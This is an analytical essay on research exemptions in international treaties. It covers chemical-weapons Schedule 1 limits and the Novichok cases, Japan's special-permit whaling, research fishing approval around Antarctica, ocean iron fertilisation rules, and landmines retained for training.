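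| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

A Schedule 1 site was therefore about 13 times as likely to be inspected as an ordinary chemical plant, and the inspection took more than twice as much staff time. At that rate, a Schedule 1 site can expect an inspection about every two and a half years. The frequency in India is similar. NACWC lists 15 Schedule 1 inspections there from 1997 to June 2024, slightly more than one every two years, out of 383 industry inspections.

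The number of states doing this work has hardly changed. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2017 and 2018* (2019) lists 23 that planned Schedule 1 work for 2019, and OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 for 2026. They include the United States, China, India, Iran and Pakistan, as well as small countries such as Singapore and Slovakia, but not Russia. OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) records that 21 of the 24 declared their 2026 plans by the October deadline, and Belgium, Finland and Serbia followed within five weeks.

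Inspections under the convention are in worse shape than declarations. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and 200 in 2024. On 23 November 2026 its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said it would freeze part of its work from 1 December because of unpaid dues (РИА Новости, *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам*, 2026). She also warned that operations could stop on 1 January (Коммерсантъ, *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января*, 2026). A month earlier, Koblentz (2026) wrote in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. OPCW members set the number of industry inspections in the yearly budget, so a long shortfall could affect Schedule 1 sites too, leaving fewer people to check the declarations that states would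 still have to file.

### One tonne against the old stockpiles

The one-tonne limit is large when measured in lethal doses but very small compared with military stockpiles. Eight states declared a combined 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons agents to the OPCW. Of this, 70,494 tonnes were Category 1 weapons, which are based on Schedule 1 chemicals, so that figure is the fairer comparison with the limit. States finished destroying the declared stocks in July 2023. By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute.

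The Category 1 stocks averaged about 8,800 tonnes for each of the eight states, while the limit is one tonne per state. A state that ignored the limit on stocks and saved a full tonne every year would need about 8,800 years to match that average. If all 193 members filled their allowance at once, they would hold 193 tonnes between them, less than 0.3% of the old total. No army could plan a campaign around such amounts, and any state that wanted a military arsenal would have to build a larger plant, which is much harder to hide than a laboratory.

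Permitted work seems to need far less than the cap allows. According to the OPCW, states together withdrew 2.9 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals from their weapons stocks for permitted purposes between 1997 and 2023. This figure is only a partial guide because it excludes newly produced chemicals, but it suggests that the drafters could have set the limit a good deal lower without hurting defensive research.

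A lower limit would have done little to prevent small attacks, however. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin. A tonne is hundreds of times that amount, and even the 10-kilogram sites can make enough in a year for an attack on that scale. Against terrorism and assassination, the useful rules are those that let outsiders know where the chemicals are and who has them.

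### The Novichok poisonings

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and the OPCW confirmed the finding in April. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died in July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the agent. On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok-type agent in his samples, and the OPCW confirmed this with its own tests.

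Russia denied responsibility for both poisonings. In 2018 its officials said there had never been a programme called Novichok and suggested that the agent might have come from Britain, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Sweden or the United States. In 2020 they said that Russian doctors had found no poison in Navalny's body. British authorities charged Russian intelligence officers over the Salisbury attack, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin had authorised it.

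In September 2017, months before the Salisbury poisoning, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. The declaration did not include any Novichok agents, and inspectors had no way to verify that it was complete.

None of Part VI's limits would have prevented the Salisbury attack, because the amount of nerve agent was minute. The OPCW's director-general mentioned a figure as high as 100 grams, but the organisation later corrected him and said the quantity was probably better described in milligrams. A state could keep that much at any type of site that Part VI allows, including a small laboratory that does not have to be declared.

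In 2018 no Novichok agent was on Schedule 1, so the caps, the single-site rule and the yearly Schedule 1 reports did not apply to them. Poisoning someone with one was still a clear breach under the purpose test, but a defence laboratory could make an unlisted nerve agent to test its detectors without having to declare it under Schedule 1. In May 2018 the Czech president, Miloš Zeman, said that a Czech military institute had made a small amount of a related agent the year before and then destroyed it. His statement suited Russia, which had named the Czech Republic as a possible source. If the agents had been listed, a Czech declaration might already have established what the institute had made and what happened to it.

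Governments had known about the agents for a long time. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet programme, disclosed the programme's existence in 1992, before the treaty opened for signature. The agents were strong candidates for Schedule 1. The criteria in NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* include lethal toxicity that would make a chemical usable as a weapon and a structure closely related to that of an agent already listed. Some governments were reluctant to list the agents, partly because a public list would reveal their chemical structures.

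### Adding the agents to the list

After Salisbury, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and Russia responded with its own proposals. On 27 November 2019, members approved changes arising from both. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), these were the first changes to the treaty's lists of chemicals since the treaty took effect, and they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical. Listing families was important because a chemist can often alter a molecule slightly and get a new substance with much the same effect.

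The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, more than two years after the Skripals collapsed. The treaty had no rules for laboratories that were already working with a newly listed chemical, so the OPCW's staff wrote some. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gave a state with such a laboratory until 2 October 2020 to declare it, if the work was to continue into 2021. The laboratory could keep working in the meantime. The first yearly report needed to cover only the period from 7 June, so these rules did not require states to report what they had made before then.

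The guidance treats omissions mildly. If inspectors at a declared site find that a state left work with one of the new chemicals out of its yearly report, they record an "issue requiring further attention" and ask for a correction, and the file stays open until the state supplies one. A separate procedure covers states that voluntarily disclose an undeclared site. This leniency is sensible when an honest laboratory has missed a deadline, and a harsher rule might discourage states from admitting omissions. But neither procedure would help find a hidden laboratory, because both apply only after a state has let inspectors in or decided to confess.

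Navalny was poisoned within eleven weeks of the date the new list took effect. The OPCW reported that the agent in his samples was structurally similar to the chemicals added in 2019 but was not itself on Schedule 1, even though the new list covered whole families of chemicals. The purpose test still applied because his poisoners had used a toxic chemical as a weapon.

If the list of chemicals had been complete in 2017, any Russian laboratory making the agent for protective purposes would have had to be at a declared site, whatever the amount. Russia is not on the 2019 or 2026 list of states planning Schedule 1 work, so it had announced no such site for those years, though it may still have been doing the work. With a complete list of chemicals, proof of production for protective purposes anywhere in Russia would have been enough to show a breach. But Russia could have replied that the laboratory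 made less than 100 grams for research, which needs no declaration, and foreign governments would still have had to find the laboratory.

### What is known about abuse of declared sites

There is no public finding that a state has used a declared Schedule 1 facility as cover for weapons work. OPCW inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024 and recorded no "uncertainties", the most serious of the three results in the OPCW's report. They found issues requiring further attention in 11 inspections, and in 108 they recommended that the state add information to its declarations. These figures combine all types of industrial site, so they do not show the results for the 11 Schedule 1 facilities.

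A clean public record is only moderate evidence of good behaviour, because the OPCW keeps most of what it learns about individual sites confidential. It withholds the name of one of the eight states that declared chemical weapons, at that state's request. A minor diversion might never become public, either because inspectors settled it quietly with the government or because they missed it. Half a gram lost in the consumption figures would be easy to miss. The inspections are better evidence against large-scale abuse, since a state would have to falsify its records of stocks, shipments and ingredients consistently for years, and would need vessels to make the chemicals.

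The best-documented violations happened away from the declared sites. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and has since amended its first declaration 20 times. The amendments added a weapons production plant, four research and development sites and work on six warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 questions inspectors had raised about its declarations were still open. In January 2019, during this dispute, Syria filed its yearly declaration of planned Schedule 1 production, which the OPCW lists as nil.

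## Letting governments license their own scientific whaling

The first paragraph of the whaling convention's Article VIII applies "notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention". It lets any member government give its own nationals a special permit to "kill, take and treat whales for purposes of scientific research". The government sets whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit", and can revoke the permit at any time. The convention has nothing like the chemical treaty's one-tonne cap or its declared laboratories.

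The second paragraph requires whalers to process the carcasses "so far as practicable" and lets the government decide what happens to the proceeds. The convention does not define scientific research or require more outside approval for a permit to take 1,000 whales than for a permit to take ten.

The International Court of Justice noted in its 2014 judgment that a 1937 whaling agreement already had the clause in almost the same wording. In written observations to the court, New Zealand (2013) cited the chairman of the 1946 negotiations, who introduced the article as exempting "certain scientific investigations" from the rules for ordinary commercial whaling. According to Greenberg, Hoff and Goulding (2002), whose *Japan's Whale Research Program and International Law* is the fullest legal defence of the Japanese hunts, governments rejected suggestions that they should have to consult the IWC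 about permits and not just inform it.

Commercial whaling was legal in 1946, so a permit was useful mainly for catches the rules otherwise banned, such as protected species or whales taken out of season. The 1982 moratorium made permits far more useful, because they became almost the only lawful way for a government bound by the ban to keep a whaling fleet working.

### Permits before and after the moratorium

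Before 1982, governments issued more than 100 special permits. Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union, South Africa and Japan all used them. According to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, Japan killed 840 whales under permit in the 31 years before the moratorium, or about 27 a year.

Other governments' objections sometimes worked. In the 1950s Britain issued a permit to test an electric harpoon. Norway objected that Article VIII did not cover this, and Britain suspended the permit before anyone killed a whale. In the early 1990s Russia held back a proposed hunt after the IWC and its scientists raised concerns about the design. Both governments gave way voluntarily, with little at stake.

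The table gives the research catches after the moratorium, totaled from the IWC's list *Total catches since 1986*. The figures include whales that crews shot but lost.

| Country and area | Period | Whales | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1986 | 69 | Minke |
| Iceland | 1986–89 | 362 | Fin and sei |
| Iceland | 2003–07 | 200 | Minke |
| Norway | 1988–94 | 289 | Minke |
| Japan, North Pacific | 1994–2004 | 1,568 | Mostly minke, Bryde's and sei |
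| Japan, Antarctic | 1987/88–2004/05 | 6,816 | Minke |

Japan took about 90% of these whales. Iceland's early hunt was small, but it made permits harder to defend as science. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's campaign report *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), Iceland exported most of the products to Japan, although the IWC had agreed by consensus in 1986 that they should go mainly to local consumers. Norway took its last research whales in 1994, a year after it resumed commercial whaling, and Iceland took its last in 2007, also a year after resuming. The timing suggests that permits had partly substituted for commercial hunts, though both research programmes may simply have finished.

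South Korea used permits for a single year. It announced a new research hunt in 2012 but never filed a proposal, according to the *2013 International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* (Rockwell, 2013).

### Japan's first Antarctic programme

Japan objected to the moratorium in time to be exempt from it, then withdrew the objection in 1986. Australia later told the International Court of Justice that the prospect of American trade sanctions had pressured Japan into withdrawing. The ban took effect for Japan after the 1986/87 season. The next season Japan began the Japanese Whale Research Program under Special Permit in the Antarctic, known as JARPA, which ran until 2005.

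Japan used the moratorium to justify the programme. The moratorium's text, reproduced in *Amendments to the Schedule*, committed the IWC to assess the ban's effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider new catch limits. Japan argued that the IWC had stopped commercial whaling because it lacked good data, so data collection should start as soon as possible.

JARPA's main aim was to estimate natural mortality, the chance that a minke whale will die of natural causes in a given year. That figure helps managers judge how many whales a hunt can remove. The programme also studied how minke whales divide into separate stocks, their role in the Antarctic ecosystem, and the effects of environmental change.

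For the mortality work, ships counted whales along survey lines, and catcher boats killed a sample so that biologists could read each animal's age from its earplug. A sample with few old whales could mean that whales were dying young, or that the population had been growing and so had more young animals than old ones. The counts were supposed to help separate these explanations by showing whether numbers were rising or falling.

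Japan's 1987 plan was to kill 825 minke whales and 50 sperm whales a year. Japan dropped the sperm whales and cut the minke figure to 300, saying that a longer programme could get accurate results from smaller yearly samples. From the 1995/96 season it raised the minke figure to 400, plus or minus 10%.

The crews usually caught the extra whales that the plus-or-minus margin allowed. In nine of the ten seasons from 1995/96 the catch, including lost whales, was between 438 and 452, and in the other it was 389. This shows that the self-imposed limit worked more as a target than as a ceiling, but it doesn't prove a commercial motive, because a research team has good reason to want a full sample.

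JARPA was much smaller than the commercial hunt it replaced. Japan took 1,941 minke whales in each of its last two commercial seasons in the Antarctic, and JARPA took less than a quarter of that number each year. But it was far larger than Japan's earlier research whaling, averaging 379 whales a season compared with 27 a year before the moratorium.

Japan issued the permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a non-profit foundation set up in 1987, which the government subsidised and supervised. The institute used four vessels and a factory ship. Greenberg and colleagues put its government grant at about $9 million a year, on top of its income from whale meat. According to IAFOR's *Whale hunting Japan* (2014), under the programme that followed JARPA the institute hired a whaling company, Kyodo Senpaku, to catch the whales, then gave the company the meat to sell to wholesalers at a price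 the government set.

Selling the meat helped pay for the science, but it also tied the institute's budget to the number of whales killed. If a scientist had answered the same question with half as many whales, the institute would have lost a good part of its income. Counting whales from a ship or taking skin samples with a dart produced no meat to sell.

### Scientific review without a veto

The only outside check on a permit was review by the IWC's Scientific Committee. Since 1979, paragraph 30 of the Schedule, the binding rulebook attached to the convention, has required governments to submit proposed permits early enough for the committee to comment. The text, in a compendium from the US Marine Mammal Commission, asks for four things:

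- the objectives of the research
- the number, sex, size and stock of the whales
- opportunities for foreign scientists to take part
- the possible effect on the stock

The IWC later added guidelines directing the committee to consider whether the research was essential for managing whales or met some other critical need, whether the methods and sample size were likely to give reliable answers, and whether non-lethal methods would do. A government could still issue the permit even if the committee found that the proposal failed on every point, because Paragraph 30 entitles the committee only to "review and comment".

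The committee also had trouble agreeing on an answer. Governments nominated most of its members, who numbered about 120 by 2000. On research whaling they split broadly along the lines of their governments' policies, though Greenberg and colleagues point out that scientists from other countries often supported Japan. When members disagreed, the committee generally recorded both views instead of adopting the majority's. A government could therefore avoid an adverse finding if it had enough supporters to prevent agreement.

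A workshop in May 1997 produced the committee's main assessment of JARPA while the programme was still running. It concluded that the results were "not required for management" under the IWC's new method of setting catch limits, which needed only data from past catches and sighting surveys. In the same sentence, the workshop said the results had "the potential to improve management" of southern minke whales by narrowing the range of scenarios used to test the method. Greenpeace quoted the first half of that sentence and Japan's defenders relied on the second, but both halves are fair.

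Gales (2013), who had sat on the committee for a decade, gave the court a much harsher account of the review in *Statement of Mr Nick Gales (expert called by Australia)*. Several scientists had warned between 1987 and 1990 that JARPA's methods could not produce usable estimates of mortality at each age. Japan disputed this, then changed how it analysed the data, but kept the lethal methods and its self-imposed catch limits. The committee had settled other polarised questions by testing the evidence and agreeing on the next piece of work, so Gales did not blame the dispute on strong feelings about killing whales. He wrote that JARPA's reviewers had no influence over what happened next.

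Gales was a witness for one side, and Japan disagreed with him about the result. Japan told the court that in 2010 the committee had accepted an estimate of natural mortality based on JARPA data. Even if that is right, the estimate came five years after the last JARPA whale died. Japan also launched a larger successor, JARPA II, in November 2005 without waiting for the committee's final review of JARPA, which took place in December 2006.

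### The case for Japan

Japan's lawyers argued first from the text of the convention. The Institute of Cetacean Research's *Japan's Whale Research Program* states that Article VIII "unequivocally" allows research permits. Greenberg and colleagues call the power to issue them an absolute sovereign right and find it hard to imagine broader wording. Japan submitted every proposal to the Scientific Committee in advance, as paragraph 30 required. The IWC asked Japan to stop in many resolutions, which Japan ignored, but resolutions are only recommendations under the convention. Ray Gambell, the IWC's long-serving secretary, said in 2000 that Japan was "acting legally within the terms of the Convention".

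The scientific argument was that some information comes only from dead whales. Besides the earplugs, biologists wanted ovaries, which record a female's breeding history, and stomach contents. The IWC secretariat agreed that researchers could get certain data only by lethal methods, at least in the short term. Japan added that darts and satellite tags, which worked on some larger species, were impractical for minke whales.

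Japan said it had a duty to sell the meat. Article VIII requires whalers to process the carcasses, evidently because its drafters thought whales too valuable to discard after study. On this view, the sales of whale meat in Japanese shops that critics complained about complied with the treaty.

Defenders also argued that JARPA did no harm to the stock. In 1990 the Scientific Committee estimated the Southern Ocean minke whale population at about 760,000, so a yearly catch of 440 would be about one whale in 1,700. By 2000 the committee no longer trusted that estimate, and early calculations pointed to an appreciably lower number, but the committee never found that the research catch endangered the population.

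Japan also saw no problem with the fact that the research might help to bring back commercial whaling. The moratorium itself called for a later review, and the convention aims at an orderly whaling industry as well as conservation. A government that wants to reopen a fishery may reasonably fund the research needed to justify doing so.

### The case against Japan

New Zealand argued that the words "thinks fit" apply to the number of whales and the other conditions, but not to "for purposes of scientific research", which is a condition that a permit either meets or fails. Treaties that let a state judge for itself usually make this explicit, as world trade rules do when they let a government take security measures "which it considers necessary". New Zealand's reading is the better one, and the court later agreed that a government's own opinion could not settle whether its whaling was for scientific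 research. This reading still leaves governments a good deal of freedom over numbers.

New Zealand also argued that producing data is not enough to make a hunt scientific. Article VIII requires governments to collect biological data from commercial whaling too, so a purely commercial fleet that followed the rules would also collect measurements and samples. New Zealand accepted that governments may allow the meat to be sold but denied that they must. The text supports this, since it requires the whales to be processed but lets the government decide what happens to the proceeds.

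Some data can only come from dead whales, but how much killing that justifies depends on who chooses the research questions. A programme designed to study age and stomach contents will always need carcasses. Gales pointed out that the IWC had deliberately left the biological measurements that JARPA collected out of its new method of setting catch limits, because earlier attempts to rely on them had failed. The committee did not use such measurements to set limits for aboriginal hunts either, although those hunts supplied plenty of samples.

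Critics also had evidence of motive. In 1983 a Japanese official said the government's goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". The next year a government-commissioned study group recommended scientific whaling as a way to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean. Japan replied that Australia had taken the statements out of context. In a hearing transcript published by the International Court of Justice (2013), Japan's counsel accepted that the research area of JARPA II roughly matched Japan's old commercial grounds. This overlap fits either side's account, because both a fleet seeking meat and scientists studying the stock that Japan hoped to hunt again would go there.

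In 2000, Gillian Triggs, an Australian international lawyer, argued that Japan's permits might be an "abuse of right", meaning the use of a legal right for a purpose other than the one it was given for. In domestic law, an example would be a landowner who builds a high fence solely to darken a neighbour's windows. Under this argument, Article VIII gives Japan a broad power, but Japan would be abusing that power if it were using it as a sham to escape the moratorium.

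Greenberg and colleagues replied that the doctrine of abuse of rights was unsettled, since national legal systems define it differently and no international tribunal had expressly held a state liable under it. In German law, for instance, a right is abused only if its holder had no legitimate purpose and meant to cause injury, and a hunt that produced research papers would be hard to condemn under that test. They also said that Triggs had assumed what she needed to prove, that research was not the main purpose. By 1997 the programme had produced 133 published and unpublished papers.

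The first reply is stronger, because a count of papers is weak evidence of whether the work needed several hundred whales a year. New Zealand avoided the problem with the doctrine by relying on good faith, an accepted rule of treaty law that requires states to use their treaty powers reasonably and for the purpose the treaty gives. But somebody still had to decide what Japan's purpose was, and nobody had asked a court to do so until Australia sued in 2010.

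### Resolutions and American pressure

The IWC could only ask Japan to stop, and it did so with shrinking majorities. In 1995 a resolution recommending that lethal research be limited to exceptional cases passed 23 to 5. In 2000 the vote against Japan's expanded North Pacific hunt was 19 to 12, and in 2003 a general resolution against special permits passed 24 to 20.

The 2000 vote also embarrassed the IWC. In its resolution, the IWC noted that the Scientific Committee "did not endorse" the North Pacific proposal. The committee's chair protested that delegates had misrepresented its work, because the committee had neither endorsed nor rejected the plan. The committee had no power to approve permits.

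The United States could back its requests with the threat of trade sanctions. Under the Pelly Amendment, the commerce secretary can certify that a country is undermining an international conservation programme, which allows the president to ban imports from that country. The United States certified Japan over research whaling in 1988, 1995 and 2000, the last time after Japan decided to add Bryde's and sperm whales to its North Pacific hunt. Norman Mineta, then commerce secretary, said Japan had "no reasonable scientific justification" for its whaling.

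The president declined to impose trade sanctions all three times. In 1988 Ronald Reagan used a separate law to deny Japan fishing rights in American waters, but Japan's allocation was already zero that year. If Australia's account is right, American pressure had worked better in 1986, when it persuaded Japan to accept the moratorium. That also made the research exemption more important to Japan, which could have continued commercial whaling if it had kept its objection, as Norway did.

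Foreign pressure may have helped keep the early research catches well below the 825 whales first proposed, although Japan gave a scientific reason for the cut. The pressure did not stop the catches from growing. Japan killed 241 whales under special permit in the season after the first certification, all in the Antarctic. In 2004 and the Antarctic season that followed, it killed 755 across the Antarctic and the North Pacific.

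## Requiring outside approval or yearly justification

The IWC's scientists could criticise a whaling permit but could not stop it. Countries have tried to control research more tightly under other treaties. The commission that regulates fishing around Antarctica must approve the larger research catches in advance. The parties to two treaties on dumping at sea have agreed on a common test for experiments that fertilise the ocean. The Mine Ban Treaty lets each member decide how many landmines to keep for training, but requires a yearly report.

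### Research fishing around Antarctica

The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) has managed fishing in the Southern Ocean since 1982. It decides by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal. The most valuable fish there is toothfish, which restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass. Commercial longliners, which lay lines of baited hooks along the seabed, do much of the toothfish research and usually sell the catch, so their owners can profit from research, as Japan's whaling fleet did.

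A government planning a small catch only has to notify the other CCAMLR members. If it plans to catch more than 50 tonnes of fish in a season, or more than 5 tonnes of toothfish, it must submit a research plan, and the ship may not start until CCAMLR has reviewed the plan. The Scientific Committee advises on whether the plan can answer its research question, and the Commission makes the decision.

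Research catches also count towards the ordinary catch limits. Under CCAMLR's *The application of conservation measures to scientific research* (2013), if an area has a limit of 300 tonnes and a research ship takes 20, commercial boats have 280 left. Where the limit is zero, the research catch set under the same measure becomes the limit for the season. The whaling moratorium also set commercial limits at zero but did not cap research catches.

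Approval covers a specific project. For the 2025/26 season, CCAMLR (2025) listed each project's government, area and target species, its limit on either tonnage or number of hauls, and any rules it needs to break. Unlike a whaling ship with a special permit, the ship must follow the other usual rules on fishing gear, closed areas, by-catch and data reporting, except where a general research exemption applies.

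Approving research in advance does not ensure that its results can be trusted. Around 2013 and 2014, the Russian longliner *Yantar 35* fished for toothfish in the Weddell Sea as part of a Russian research programme and reported catch rates that CCAMLR's scientists found implausibly high. They noticed the problem because they could compare the rates with figures from other ships. The ship might have found an unusually rich patch of seabed, or it might have caught the fish elsewhere and logged them as research.

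CCAMLR had no investigators of its own, so in 2014 it asked Russia to investigate, and it raised the subject again in 2015. The Russian delegation presented its findings in 2016 in *Results of inquiry concerning activity of Russian fishing vessel "Yantar-35"*. Russia was thus investigating research it had sponsored, and the other members waited two years for the result. In the meantime the Scientific Committee set aside the ship's data and did not use them to estimate the stock, which protected the science but came too late to affect the catch.

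The consensus rule makes CCAMLR stricter about approving research voyages than about punishing violations. Any member can block a plan to fish for research in a closed area, but a government can also use its veto to protect its own ship when the ship is suspected of breaking the rules. Dialogue Earth's *Controversy over Russian vessel in Antarctica reveals CCAMLR shortcomings* describes a 2020 case that did not involve research. New Zealand presented aerial photographs as evidence that another Russian ship, the *Palmer*, had fished illegally. Russia said the photographs showed signs of editing and demanded "neutral evidence". It kept the *Palmer* off CCAMLR's list of illegal fishing vessels, so the ship could go on fishing in Antarctic waters that season.

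### Fertilising the ocean

In large parts of the ocean, a shortage of iron limits plankton growth. Adding iron can set off a bloom that absorbs carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon sinks when the plankton die. In 2007 several private companies planned to release large quantities of iron to slow climate change. Dotto and Pelkey (2015) say in *Assessing Scientific Legitimacy* that the bad publicity forced governments to reconsider the rules.

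The rules come from the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, which control dumping at sea. Both treaties distinguish dumping from placement, which means putting material in the sea for a purpose other than disposal that does not conflict with the treaty's aims. In 2008 the parties used this distinction to exempt research, deciding that legitimate ocean fertilisation research could count as placement and that any other ocean fertilisation "should not be allowed" (quoted in Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR*, 2025).

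That left the question of what made research legitimate. The parties answered it two years later with an assessment framework, set out in IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010)* (2010). The IMO is the International Maritime Organization, which hosts the treaties' secretariat. The assessment has four steps:

1. Officials check that the project is ocean fertilisation and has "proper scientific attributes". The scientists must explain why other methods could not answer their question, submit to peer review and commit to publishing the results. A project that fails cannot go further without revision.
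2. An environmental assessment covers the site, the amount and composition of the material, where currents will carry it, and what it may do to marine life. The possible harms include toxic algae, loss of oxygen in deep water, and "nutrient robbing", in which a bloom uses up nutrients that would have fed plankton elsewhere. The assessment rates each risk by its likelihood and severity and sets out how to reduce it.
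3. The responsible government decides, but only after completing every earlier step. It should seek consent from all countries with jurisdiction and all those in the region that the experiment might affect. Any approval should be for a fixed area and period, and the government should publish the assessment along with its decision.
4. The government reports the observed effects through the secretariat. If the results differ from the predictions, it can change the conditions or revoke the approval.

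This procedure applies to experiments of every size. IMO's *Assessment Framework* states that a small project may need to supply less information, but that governments should not set their own thresholds for exempting projects. This means more paperwork, but an exemption like the chemical treaty's for small laboratories could let a company avoid the procedure by splitting one large release into many small ones.

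The first step also bars any financial or economic gain directly from the experiment or its outcomes, and under it economic interests should not influence the design. A shipowner can still charge for the voyage, and an inventor may later profit from a patent, but a company could not pay for an experiment by selling credits for the carbon it removed. The bar removes a reason to make an experiment larger than its question requires, but it also cuts off a source of money for research that governments may be unwilling to fund.

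The test is thorough, but national governments apply it. If an experiment is in a state's own waters, that state takes the lead; otherwise, the states involved agree on one of them to lead. The lead state has to consider peer reviewers' views but does not have to follow them. The framework also instructs it to seek other countries' consent, but does not specify what happens if they refuse, so they have no clear veto. A government that wants an experiment to go ahead can still license it, though it has to publish its reasons.

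### The iron release off Canada

In July 2012 a Canadian company, the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, released about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off British Columbia. This was several times more than scientists had used in any earlier experiment. The people of Old Massett, a Haida village, had put up most of the money, about 2.5 million Canadian dollars. They hoped the iron would cause a plankton bloom that fed young salmon, and that the company could recover the cost by selling carbon credits. Russ George, an American businessman who had led one of the iron ventures of 2007, helped to run the project.

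The company called its work research and collected data at sea, but no government had approved it under the 2010 framework. The plan to sell carbon credits would probably have broken the framework's rule against financial gain. The framework excludes conventional aquaculture and mariculture, so the company might have argued that the project was fish farming. But the framework defines ocean fertilisation by the "principal intention of stimulating primary productivity", meaning plankton growth, and the company wanted plankton to grow whether the benefit came from salmon or carbon.

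The release became widely known only in October, when newspapers reported it. Canadian officials said they had not authorised it, and investigators searched the company's offices the following year. Catches of pink salmon in the region were high in 2013, and the project's supporters partly credited the iron. But salmon numbers vary widely from year to year, and a single release with no comparable untreated area could not show what had caused the increase. A peer reviewer would probably have raised that objection before the ship sailed.

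The framework works better for scientists who need a government's permission and money. In January 2009, before the framework was finished, Germany's research ministry halted a German-Indian iron experiment in the Southern Ocean while outside institutes reviewed the environmental risks, then let it proceed. The ministry could do this because a public institute was running the expedition. A private company that never applies for approval can avoid the assessment unless a government finds out in time and has a domestic law it is willing to enforce.

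### The 2013 amendment

In October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the research rule binding. It would apply to a list of marine geoengineering techniques, meaning deliberate large-scale interventions in the ocean. The list contains only ocean fertilisation so far, but the parties can add others. Research on a listed technique would need a government permit, and governments would have to forbid any other use unless the list allowed it.

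The amendment is still not in force. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* lists nine states that had accepted it by 2025: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Canada is not among them. According to the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*, such amendments take effect after two-thirds of the parties accept them, and then only for the parties that have accepted. The London Protocol has more than 50 parties, so after twelve years the amendment had about a quarter of the acceptances it needed.

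Until then the parties still rely on the 2008 and 2010 resolutions, as they confirmed in IMO's *Notification of amendments to the LP 1996* (2013). The resolutions express what governments have agreed to do but are weaker than treaty obligations. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025) reports that governments were reminded again at the parties' 2025 meeting that the amendment needed more acceptances.

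Commercial activity has grown. In IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, issued at the same meeting, the parties noted that private companies were doing some of this work and that it could cause harm. They also planned to discuss further what the rule against financial gain means. That question matters more now than in 2010 because some companies hope to fund ocean trials by selling carbon credits. A strict reading would rule out that business model, while a loose one would give companies a financial reason to run larger trials.

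### Landmines kept for training

The Mine Ban Treaty, which took effect in 1999, forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Article 3 lets them keep some for developing and teaching methods of detecting, clearing and destroying mines, but no more than "the minimum number absolutely necessary". The negotiators set no figure, although several delegations said in 1997 that they had in mind hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands.

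"Absolutely necessary" is a stricter standard than the purpose tests in the biological and chemical treaties, but each government judges for itself whether it complies. Members must report by 30 April every year how many mines they keep, what types they are, and which institutions hold them. Since 2005 they have also been able to use a voluntary form to describe how they used the mines and what they plan to do with the rest. At a review conference in Oslo in 2019, they promised to re-examine their numbers every year and destroy any excess. Other members can ask questions at treaty meetings, but nobody can order a government to keep fewer mines.

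In the early 2020s more than 60 states together kept well over 100,000 mines. Members have destroyed more than 55 million, so the mines kept are a small fraction of one percent of that number, and the exemption has not preserved the old arsenals. But the numbers varied between countries far more than training needs seem to explain. Many countries kept none and trained their deminers with replicas or disarmed mines, while others kept thousands. Bangladesh had about 12,000, and Finland kept about 16,500 when, in 2015, it finished destroying its stockpile of roughly a million.

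Yearly reports make it easy to check whether a state's stock is too large. A state that keeps 3,000 mines and uses up 30 a year has enough for a century. Djibouti and Nigeria each kept around 3,000 for more than a decade without reporting that they had used up any. The mines may still have been used, because a trainer can bury the same mine many times to test a detector. But a state that reuses its mines needs fewer of them, so reuse does little to justify keeping thousands.

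Missing reports make retained stocks harder to check. In recent years only about half of the members have filed a report, and some have gone many years without filing one. The last figure for such a state may be badly out of date, and nobody visits its depots to count the mines. Some governments have still cut their stocks after reviewing them. Thailand destroyed the last of its retained mines, about 3,000, in 2019 while it still had minefields to clear, so a country can evidently train deminers without a large store of live mines.

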